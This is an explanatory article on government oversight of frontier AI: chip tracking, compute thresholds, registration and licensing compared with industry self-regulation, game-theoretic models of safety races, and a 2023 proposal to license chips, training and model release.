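# Government licensing of AI chips and training compared with industry self-oversight

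## What tracking, licensing and self-oversight of AI mean

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules and checks that restrain how companies develop and release AI systems. It takes two broad forms. In one, governments track the specialised chips that AI needs, require a licence for the largest projects and punish those who evade the rules. In the other, self-oversight, developers write, monitor and enforce the rules themselves, alone or together. One argument for government oversight is that rules binding everyone are easier to enforce than promises and give each firm less reason to stay out or cheat. Whether that holds depends on who owns the chips, who may inspect them, who can refuse approval, and what happens to a firm that withdraws.

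### From chip to released model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through a training run, a computation that processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

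The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers collect and clean the data, pre-train a base model on it, and then refine the model in post-training, partly with human feedback. They combine the result with other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, then release the system, and finally monitor and update it. A developer can release a system by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can strip out their safeguards more easily.

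Hardware matters most in pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips, processors that perform many calculations at once. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts both the original run and later fine-tuning towards it.

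Producing an AI model involves four kinds of company. The chip designer is most often Nvidia, and the manufacturer of the most advanced chips is usually TSMC of Taiwan. A cloud provider buys chips in bulk, houses them in data centres and rents out computing time. A developer trains the model, often on rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule for developers and a rule for chip owners therefore apply to partly different firms, and a cloud provider may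 know of a large training run that the developer has told nobody else about.

### Why regulators look to the chips

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is several years old. In 2020, researchers from OpenAI remarked that chips come from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, quoted the remark in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk. The standard statement of the argument is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It compares computing hardware with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and talented people) and finds that hardware differs from them in four ways.

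Computing power is detectable. A large data centre can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts, and its builder needs permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by disconnecting it. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because copying them costs almost nothing. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models can also spread beyond their developers' control. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, according to Markus Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

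The third property is that hardware's contribution to training can be calculated, while a research team's talent can't be. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each one performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For illustration, 30,000 chips that each sustain a round 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), just over New York's threshold. Someone with 3,000 of the same chips would need almost three years to get there. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate which thresholds its owner could cross, and how soon.

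Finally, few firms make the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Those market shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may well have changed since. Sastry and colleagues rate computing hardware "high" on all four properties and rate no other input "high" on any of them.

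The argument has limits, several of which its proponents concede. Observers can see a data centre without knowing what work it is doing, and most data centres also run ordinary software. Outsiders can only roughly estimate even the total number of chips a company uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using the equivalent of between 1.0 and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, a range too wide to show whether it had more than OpenAI. A legal duty to report chip holdings would narrow that range considerably.

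Developers also rely less on single huge training runs than they once did. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a finished model can gain ability by computing for longer on each question, so a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may take only 10²⁴. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and techniques for spreading a training run over several sites. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier. These changes weaken compute thresholds more than chip tracking, because heavy use of a model also requires many chips. Neither method catches models small enough for consumer hardware.

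### Five degrees of oversight

Several arrangements fall between a firm's own rulebook and a permit that an official can withhold, and people often use the same word for different ones. Asking who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who can punish violations helps to distinguish them.

| Degree | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The firm | The firm, or an auditor it chooses | The firm's own managers and board |
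| Joint voluntary commitment | Several firms, sometimes with a government | The firms, their peers, and any outsiders they admit | Nobody in law; customers, investors and peers can withdraw goodwill |
| Legal duty to disclose | A legislature says what firms must publish; firms supply the content | A public authority and anyone who reads the documents | A court or authority, for silence or falsehood |
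| Registration | A legislature or agency | The agency that keeps the register | A court or agency, for acting unregistered or filing false facts |
| Licence | A legislature or agency, including the conditions | The agency, before the act and after it | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission; often a court too |

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These private policies describe how each firm plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. A voluntary commitment makes such a plan a public promise, but the commitment itself carries no legal penalty if the firm breaks it. Oversight can remain voluntary even when a government takes part. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and has no statutory power to require it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*,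 Anderljung and colleagues think self-regulation is useful mainly as groundwork, because it produces standards and expertise that a later law can draw on, and they expect it to be insufficient on its own for frontier models.

A law that requires firms to disclose their safety rules can also penalize them for breaking those rules. The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Each firm writes its own framework, but failing to follow it is a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

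Registration means that a firm files certain facts with the government, usually before it acts, and may then go ahead. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare it to ticking a box: the purpose is to let officials watch a limited set of activities and respond when something goes wrong. New York has this too. Under the same act no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years. The act calls the filing a "disclosure statement", but it works as registration. Tracking applies the same idea to hardware and computation, as a duty to record who holds AI chips or runs large training jobs, and to report changes. The Asterisk essay proposes a register built on the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on their chips, with an update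 whenever a chip changes hands and advance notice of large training runs. (A register holds only what owners report, which is one reason for the interest in technical checks on a chip's location.)

Under a licensing system, the law forbids an activity unless an agency approves the applicant. To sell a vaccine in the United States, for example, a manufacturer has to submit its studies and wait for a long review, which sometimes includes a plant inspection. Ordinary enforcement penalises a firm after the fact, whereas licensing lets the regulator step in beforehand, which matters most where the harm would be hard to reverse. AI licences could be required for releasing a model or for training one. *Frontier AI Regulation* makes the case for licensing training on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before release and that developers already use models internally by then. One 2023 proposal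 would license chips as well as training and release.

Regulators may not know enough to run such a system. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a register without licensing, on the ground that safety tests and standards for AI are still too immature for anyone to enforce with confidence. In an executive order of June 2026, the US government also expressly ruled out any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution.

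A policy's name is a poor guide to how it works. The simplest test of whether a policy is a licensing system is whether an official can refuse approval. Guha and colleagues give the example of American pesticide "registration", which is really licensing because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product. They add that a disclosure duty can work like a ban if compliance is expensive enough.

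### Enforcing a rule, and escaping it

Enforcement requires detecting a breach, attributing it to a person or firm, proving it, and penalising it. If any of these steps fails, the offender goes unpunished.

If a developer secretly trains a model above a reporting threshold, an employee might reveal it, or a cloud provider might notice from its billing records, which already show chip-hours and types of hardware. Researchers have built software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, though Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Attribution gets harder if the developer splits the job among several providers, because none of them sees the whole job.

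Proof is probably the weakest step currently. The European threshold relies on figures that developers report themselves, as did the American one, which the US government has since revoked. Ansari finds that no jurisdiction in the survey has an independent technical way to verify these figures. Meters inside the chips might provide one. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

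Penalties could include fines, the loss of a licence, confiscation of chips or a halt to the training run. They would have to come quickly, within weeks or months according to the Asterisk essay, because developers train and release models so fast. The essay contrasts this with the American antitrust case against the Bell telephone company, which took about a decade.

Self-oversight and government rules tend to be weak at different steps of enforcement. A developer knows what it is training, so it can easily detect, attribute and prove a violation internally, but it would then have to punish itself. A regulator has plenty of power to punish but can see little of what happens inside a data centre, which is why Anderljung and colleagues want any enforcing authority to be able to demand information, inspect sites and require audits.

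Defection takes three forms: a firm can refuse to join an agreement, breach it while a member, or leave. Only breach involves breaking a rule, since a firm that refuses never accepted the rule and one that leaves may do so openly. A statute binds a firm without its consent, so the firm cannot refuse or leave. It can escape only by breaching the statute or by moving its work somewhere the statute does not reach, which is called leakage. Much of the case for a universal regime, one whose rules bind every relevant developer and chip holder whether or not they agree, rests on this difference between agreements and statutes.

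"Universal" can mean every firm in a country or every country. A legislature can cover every firm by passing a law, but the law applies only within its jurisdiction. New York's act, for example, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Covering every country requires governments to agree, and a government can refuse, breach or leave a treaty much as a firm can with a pledge. Compliance is also harder to check internationally. In Ansari's survey of 20 hardware-based oversight methods, the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters, are the furthest from ready.

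## Why a firm may refuse or break a voluntary agreement

A firm can earn more by ignoring a safety rule even if it believes the rule would benefit the whole industry. Suppose two AI firms have each promised to test every new model for three months before release. The table shows what each would earn, in made-up units, depending on whether each firm complies (runs the tests) or defects (skips them). Firm A's payoff is listed first.

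| | Firm B complies | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A complies** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Firm A defects** | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, have made a voluntary agreement. If B complies, A earns 10 by complying and 14 by defecting, because it releases first and takes some of B's customers. If B defects, A earns 4 by complying and 6 by defecting. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both defect and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless, and the promise doesn't change the outcome because breaking it carries no penalty.

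In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that a race to the bottom starts when one company speeds up by spending less on safety. This lowers its rivals' chances of finishing first, which gives them a reason to spend less too. The race depends on a real advantage in coming first. Askell and her co-authors concede that AI may not offer one, because a later entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's research and knows more about the market. They also ask why drug companies, which profit from speed as well, don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

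### Who pays the penalty

If a defector pays a fine, F, with probability p, the fine costs it p × F on average. The most a firm can gain by defecting is 4 (14 instead of 10), so complying is always best once p × F exceeds 4. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than the defector earned. If they catch four in five, the fine need only exceed 5. Much of the economic case for tracking chips and training runs is that a regulator that detects most violations can deter them with fines that firms are able to pay. The size of the fine still matters. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would not by itself deter a firm that expected to gain $2 million by breaking the rule, even if detection were certain.

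The effect of a fine also depends on whom it binds. Suppose the fine is part of a voluntary agreement, only signatories can incur it, and p × F is 5. If both firms sign, both comply and earn 10. If only A signs, A still complies, since defecting would leave it with 6 − 5 = 1 rather than 4, while B defects and earns 14. Each firm therefore earns more by staying out: 14 rather than 10 if the other signs, and 6 rather than 4 if it doesn't. These are the payoffs in the original table, with "signs" in place of "complies". The fine removes the incentive to break the agreement but leaves an incentive to refuse it, and a heavier fine wouldn't help, because a firm that hasn't signed never pays it.

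Under a universal regime, no firm can stay out. With the same expected fine of 5, a firm that complies earns 10 if its rival complies and 4 if its rival defects, while a firm that defects earns 9 and 1. Both firms therefore comply, and both are better off than they were without the rule. A firm can rationally ask for a law that it would never follow on its own, as long as the law also covers its rivals, which is roughly what several AI companies asked for in 2026.

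Universal coverage doesn't make up for poor enforcement, though. If the chance of being fined, p, is 0.2 and the fine, F, is only 9, the expected fine is 1.8 and both firms still defect. After fines they earn an average of 4.2 each, less than with no rule. An agreement can also overcome refusal without a statute if it takes effect only once every firm has signed. Signing then leads to 10 when the others sign and 6 when they don't, so no firm loses by signing. Such an agreement still needs someone to detect breaches and collect the fine.

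### What changes when firms meet again

The best reply to the argument so far is that companies deal with one another for years. Suppose each firm complies until the other defects, and then defects forever. If w is the weight a firm gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's, constant compliance is worth 10 + 10w + 10w² + ..., or 10/(1 − w). A firm that cheats earns 14 once and 6 in every later period, for a total of 14 + 6w/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good whenever w is 0.5 or more. Most firms presumably value next year's profit at well over half of this year's, so the threat of retaliation could keep both complying without any fine or regulator.

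Repetition also gives trust a use. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation:

- more confidence that the other side will cooperate
- a larger gain from mutual cooperation
- a smaller loss for a firm whose cooperation the other does not return
- a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperative rival
- a worse outcome when everyone defects

In the single-round example, greater confidence that B will comply only raises what A expects to gain by defecting. In the repeated game at w = 0.9, A gets 100 from lasting cooperation and 68 from cheating a cooperative rival. If B turns out to be a cheat, A loses only 2 by complying at first. A should therefore start by complying if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that B will too.

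Compliance is harder to sustain because an AI race may end. One developer might gain a lead that nobody can close, or the technology might change the industry so much that earlier threats no longer matter. Let q be the chance, after each period, that the game stops and nobody earns anything more. The weight on future payoffs then falls from w to w × (1 − q). At w = 0.9, compliance fails once q passes about 44%. Trust becomes a problem well before that point. At q = 40%, A must be about 74% confident in B before complying is worthwhile. If the race instead ends with a prize for the leader, the incentive to cheat is even stronger.

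Slow detection also weakens the incentive to comply. If B needs two periods to notice that A has cheated, A collects 14 twice, and compliance requires a weight of at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. With w = 0.9, compliance then fails once the chance of ending passes 21%. Askell and colleagues remark that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. They also point out that firms may disagree about what counts as a breach of a vague commitment. If retaliation is permanent, a misunderstanding could then end cooperation for good, and they see some strategic value in forgiveness.

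### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

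When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero, which suggests that firms could achieve a good deal without a regulator by building trust. Surprisingly, with enmity back at 1, the risk for two teams rises from 50% to 67% if they know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

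The finding by Armstrong and colleagues seems to count against any rule that makes developers report their progress, but in their model each team chooses only once and can't respond to a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously, and in their model secrecy is the danger. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. Each firm can either race or slow to the pace of safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

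Whether firms keep pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would cut the profits of racing by as much as the rising rate in their model does. In their model, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting pacing from an even start is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these thresholds, firms may settle into either. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

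In the middle range, the threat of an all-out race can hold both firms to a slower pace, much as in the repeated game above. The threat works only if a rival notices cheating soon enough. A firm that can develop in private for long enough builds a lead that later retaliation won't erase, so Fudenberg and Koh see a benefit in having outside evaluators report on models before release. At the low end, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing, so even complete trust between them wouldn't stop the race. The model counts disaster only as lost profit, and a risk too small to worry two companies might still be far too large for everyone else.

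The conclusion that great danger restrains a race is also disputable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which competitors keep racing if the first mover's advantage is large enough, however big the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second destroys the value of waiting.

A laboratory that limits its research alone may reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than if its competitors also did so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which three laboratories each spend half their computing power on research to make models more capable. The chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls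 to 57%. If all three cut to 0.06%, it falls to 6%. If the limit is 10% instead, the risk falls to 68% when one laboratory adopts it and 52% when all three do.

Each of the three laboratories may refuse or break an agreement because it bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. A racing laboratory would accept another month of delay only if the delay cut the hazard by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided jointly. If the starting risk is 25%, the multiple falls to about 7, so the case for a common rule is weaker when the danger is lower, though it doesn't disappear.

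Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold. The model limits how far this conclusion can be taken, because each laboratory picks one research share and sticks to it, so it can't punish a rival that breaks its word. Gan accepts that strategies that change over time could alter the results. The model also raises a problem for supporters of regulation, because a universal rule that covers safety work but not speed would leave most of the race in place. When every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, since all three respond by racing faster.

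Experimenters have started to run AI development races as games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one in which an unsafe step moves a company forward 1.5 units and a safe step moves it 1 unit. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe play earns more in every round but raises the risk that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used a similar race, found that players turned to unsafe development when they were behind. If real firms behave the same way, the signatory furthest behind is the most likely to break a pledge. However, the finding came from exploratory analysis, and only the player who took the risk could be harmed by it.

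### Evidence in favour of commitments

Regulators can be wrong to assume that safer development is better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this question using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. In its baseline model, players who skip precautions develop faster and save money, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, safe development is better for the group if the chance of a setback is above 33%, but players adopt it voluntarily only above 78%. Between those figures, regulation helps because players would otherwise choose the unsafe course at the group's expense. Below 33%, a rule against taking the risk does harm because taking it is better for everyone in the race.

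The middle zone of risk grows as more teams join the race, until hardly any level of risk is high enough to make them all careful on their own. In a long race, however, steady profits along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe conduct tends to spread without intervention. Han and colleagues find that a regulator might then do better to encourage some risk-taking.

A regulator seldom knows the odds of a setback in advance, so if it punishes every risk, it will sometimes punish useful ones. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests an alternative. In its model, two players may commit to act safely before each race, and the commitment holds only if both accept it. The other player or an outside institution can penalize anyone who signs and then cheats by slowing them down, but nobody punishes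 a player who openly refuses to sign.

The commitments worked better than punishing all unsafe conduct. When the risk was low, players stayed out of the commitments and innovated freely, whereas punishing everyone who acted unsafely had suppressed much of that innovation when punishment was effective and burdened the punisher little. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful players committed, kept their word and punished cheats. Where punishment was inefficient, unsafe conduct was less common than under punishment alone. When penalties were weak, some players signed and then cheated.

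This result differs from the payoff example, in which refusing to sign was the best choice, because in this model a player who is willing to commit acts unsafely towards anyone who refuses. A player who refuses no longer gets the payoff of 14 from exploiting a careful rival, so the arrangement works like an agreement that takes effect only when everybody signs. It may be hard to reproduce among many developers, since a firm can't easily be careful towards one competitor and careless towards another with the same AI model.

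The result also lends less support to ordinary company pledges than the title suggests. Han and colleagues have in mind binding agreements, perhaps legal contracts, that penalize a breach, and most voluntary commitments in AI have no such penalty. A setback in their model also hurts only the player who took the risk, so "better for everyone" means better for the players. If an accident would also hurt the public, fewer risks would be worth taking, and letting a developer opt out would be harder to defend.

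### Why firms regulate themselves anyway

Companies sometimes accept costly rules that no law requires, partly out of conscience. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Employees at technology companies have shown that they care about what their products do. Firms also have commercial motives for accepting such rules, and each one changes the payoffs in the table.

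Customers can reward a careful firm by paying it a premium. If that premium were worth more than 4, the firm would do better to comply even without the threat of a fine. But customers have to be able to tell which firms are careful. This is difficult with AI, since even the developers of a neural network struggle to explain its decisions or predict its failures, and buyers know much less. Outside audits and published test results could help if customers trust them.

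Firms in one industry also share a reputation. A serious accident at one AI company could frighten customers away from the others, so careful firms have good reason to set common standards and monitor careless ones. A careless firm has less reason to follow those standards because it considers only its own losses. If it gains more from skipping safety tests than it risks in its own future sales, it will skip them, whatever its competitors stand to lose. Shared reputation therefore better explains why an industry sets up a joint scheme than why every member would obey it.

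Industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off a stricter law, as Askell and colleagues note, and this can be well worth the effort for a group of companies. But if the scheme succeeds, firms that ignored it escape the law too, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to others. While a law looks likely, breaking a pledge also risks bringing it on. Once legislators lose interest, the pledge is as burdensome as before but no longer helps the firms avoid a law.

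## A 2023 proposal to license AI chips, training and release

A law that covers every firm has to specify which acts need permission, at what size the requirement begins and who can refuse permission. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a short memo, is an early attempt to settle those details for AI. It is unsigned and undated, but its references place it in 2023, since it cites a preprint from April of that year and treats the leak of Meta's LLaMA model as recent.

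The memo may have a connection with RAND, a US research organisation. In August 2023 RAND's president, Jason Matheny, called for oversight of hardware, training and deployment, a plan summarised in RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023). Matheny wanted a federal regulator to track and license large concentrations of AI chips, according to GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023). A month later Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, presented a similar plan to the Senate. Alstott's testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), warns of "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived", and the memo contains the same words. This doesn't prove who wrote the memo, because the phrase could have been copied in either direction.

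### The case against optional review

The memo acknowledges that companies had begun to test their models. OpenAI had published safety results for GPT-4, including some from outside testers, and DeepMind and Anthropic were setting up similar work. But review was voluntary, many developers skipped it, and competition rewarded those who dropped safety, the same dilemma as in the payoff table for firms A and B. The memo adds that a firm that tests honestly may still leave a known flaw in place because fixing it would cost more than the firm stands to gain, even if the harm to society is enormous. The memo also says that only government involvement can bring in the specialists needed to test for nuclear and biological dangers.

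Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues examined how much of the same three-part scheme the US government could put in place without a new law in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). They also compared it with voluntary agreements between developers. They write that universal regimes run by government would be preferable, notably because they are easier to enforce and give companies no economic incentive to refuse, but they give this argument only one sentence. Most of the advantage depends on the regime being universal, and the legal routes in the memo differ considerably in how universal a regime they would allow.

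### Chips, training and release

The memo divides oversight into hardware (the chips), creation (the training run) and proliferation (the release). Anyone can release a model by uploading a file anonymously, so officials can prevent a dangerous release only if they already know the model exists, which requires oversight of training. But a developer can hide a training run on undeclared chips, so oversight of training requires a record of who holds large numbers of chips.

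A licensed chip owner would have to show adequate cybersecurity and report large training runs. A developer licensed to train a model would have to do so in ways that made the model less likely to reveal classified nuclear information, design biological or cyber weapons, or escape like a computer worm. The developer could then release the model only if it passed an independent evaluation. The requirements would be lighter for a developer that kept the weights and sold access through a website, because the developer could still correct the model later.

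Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, shows how this could work for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need permission to train a model in one of them and further permission to release it. Smith also considers a single licence at release, with conditions on how the developer trained the model. The weakness of a single licence is that another country could steal the model from a poorly secured data centre before the developer had applied for anything.

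Chip tracking can't replace the training and release licences, because the same chips have many harmless uses. A release licence is still needed after a training licence, because a developer could split a run into segments below the threshold, though with some drawbacks, and a review before training may miss something. The memo suggests using a model's size to trigger the release review. At the time, a few dozen models had more than 100 billion parameters. The memo acknowledges that control largely ends once a model is published, since someone with very few chips can adapt it for a harmful purpose and upload the result anonymously.

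### What the thresholds would catch

The memo proposed requiring a licence to gather more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and another for a training run above about 10²⁷ bit operations. Bit operations are the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers they handle. At 16-bit precision, the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At 8-bit precision it is twice that, so a developer who could train at lower precision could do more operations before needing a licence. According to the memo, a run above the threshold would cost more than $10 million and was just beyond the frontier.

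The table shows how long such runs take if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% of that capacity goes to useful work. The right-hand column uses the 10²⁶ threshold that later became common.

| Chips | Time to the memo's threshold | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 years | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 6 months | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 18 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | under 2 days | 3 days |

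In 2023, a developer needed about 5,000 chips to cross the training threshold within a year, so the regulator would have heard of the developer well before it crossed.

The memo's thresholds soon became outdated. By September 2023 Alstott was proposing thresholds of 10,000 chips and 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of that October also used 10²⁶, and a California bill of 2024 added a second test, that the model cost at least $100 million to build, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* A US export rule of early 2025 let buyers in many countries import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The memo had proposed requiring a licence for that many chips within the US. A limit of 1,000 chips would now burden many firms that operate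 far below the scale of frontier developers.

A regulator can correct the chip count by raising it, but the training threshold is harder to set because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

### Three legal routes

The memo proposes three ways to create these duties in American law and would pursue them all at once, because each leaves gaps.

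The government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts and grants. According to the memo, this is the only existing power that could cover chips, training and release together. The memo cites as precedent the Common Rule on research with human subjects, which it describes as binding recipients of federal money in all their research, including research the government doesn't fund. The federal government is a major customer of the few companies that supply AI hardware and cloud computing, so conditions on those suppliers and their customers would reach many developers, including some abroad. The memo estimates that this would take at least two years.

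Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably uphold such conditions in contracts, but they see a weaker legal basis for a president to attach them to grants, because Congress holds the power to spend. A company could also refuse the conditions, much as it could refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, but it would have to give up federal money. A developer that rents its chips would find it harder to refuse, because it would also need a cloud provider with no federal business.

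Existing statutes cover parts of the scheme. The Korean War-era Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry, which would support tracking but not licensing. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 order that required developers to report on powerful models. Bullock and colleagues found the public arguments against this use weak, but noted that earlier demands under the same power had mostly been one-off surveys. The US government has since revoked the order.

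The memo discusses two existing powers for licensing releases, the Atomic Energy Act and export controls. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on nuclear weapons, and this restriction might cover a model that can generate such data. Bullock and colleagues rate this use as somewhat unlikely without new legislation, partly because a court could see it as an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Export controls have a similar problem. They generally exempt anything published without restriction, and in the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. The US government's January 2025 export rule for model weights excluded open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Existing powers are therefore weakest against open-weight releases, which worry Bullock and colleagues most.

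A new law could require every firm in the country to get licenses for chips, training and release, with criminal penalties for evasion. Bullock and colleagues say the executive couldn't build the complete regime without Congress. Even a statute might face the free-speech objection if it restricted publication. They think the government's position may be stronger for model weights than for other software, because weights only tell a computer what to do and people cannot read them.

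### Checking a declared training run

A training licence is of little use if its holder can train something other than what it declared. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a DeepMind language model, describes how a regulator could check what a developer trained. The design assumes that the developer will cheat whenever it can still appear to comply.

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds a portion of the weights. In the first step of the check, each chip's built-in software copies its portion at random moments and stores a hash of it. The hash is a short fingerprint that lets an inspector recognise the weights later without revealing them. The timing is random because a developer who could predict it could swap in false weights just before each copy.

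The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and periodic copies of the whole model. When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the developer has to produce the transcript of the run that created it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspector picks a few stretches between saved copies, reruns only those and checks that the results are close to the recorded ones. They won't match exactly because the hardware introduces small random differences. The two sides do this on a neutral cluster with no outside connection, which keeps the developer's data and weights secret. The inspector can then establish how much computation went into the model, what kinds of data it learned from and how it performs on agreed tests.

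Inspectors examine only a random sample of chips, so they need a register of who owns each one. They check the chips physically because an owner with unlimited access could defeat the built-in security, but would find it hard to do so without leaving damage. If a share x of the chips carries fingerprints from an illegal run, s random inspections will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ˢ. Four inspections give a 94% chance of detection if half the chips were used in the run, but if only 1% were used, it takes 230 inspections to reach 90%.

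This could be affordable even worldwide. For a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that roughly 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

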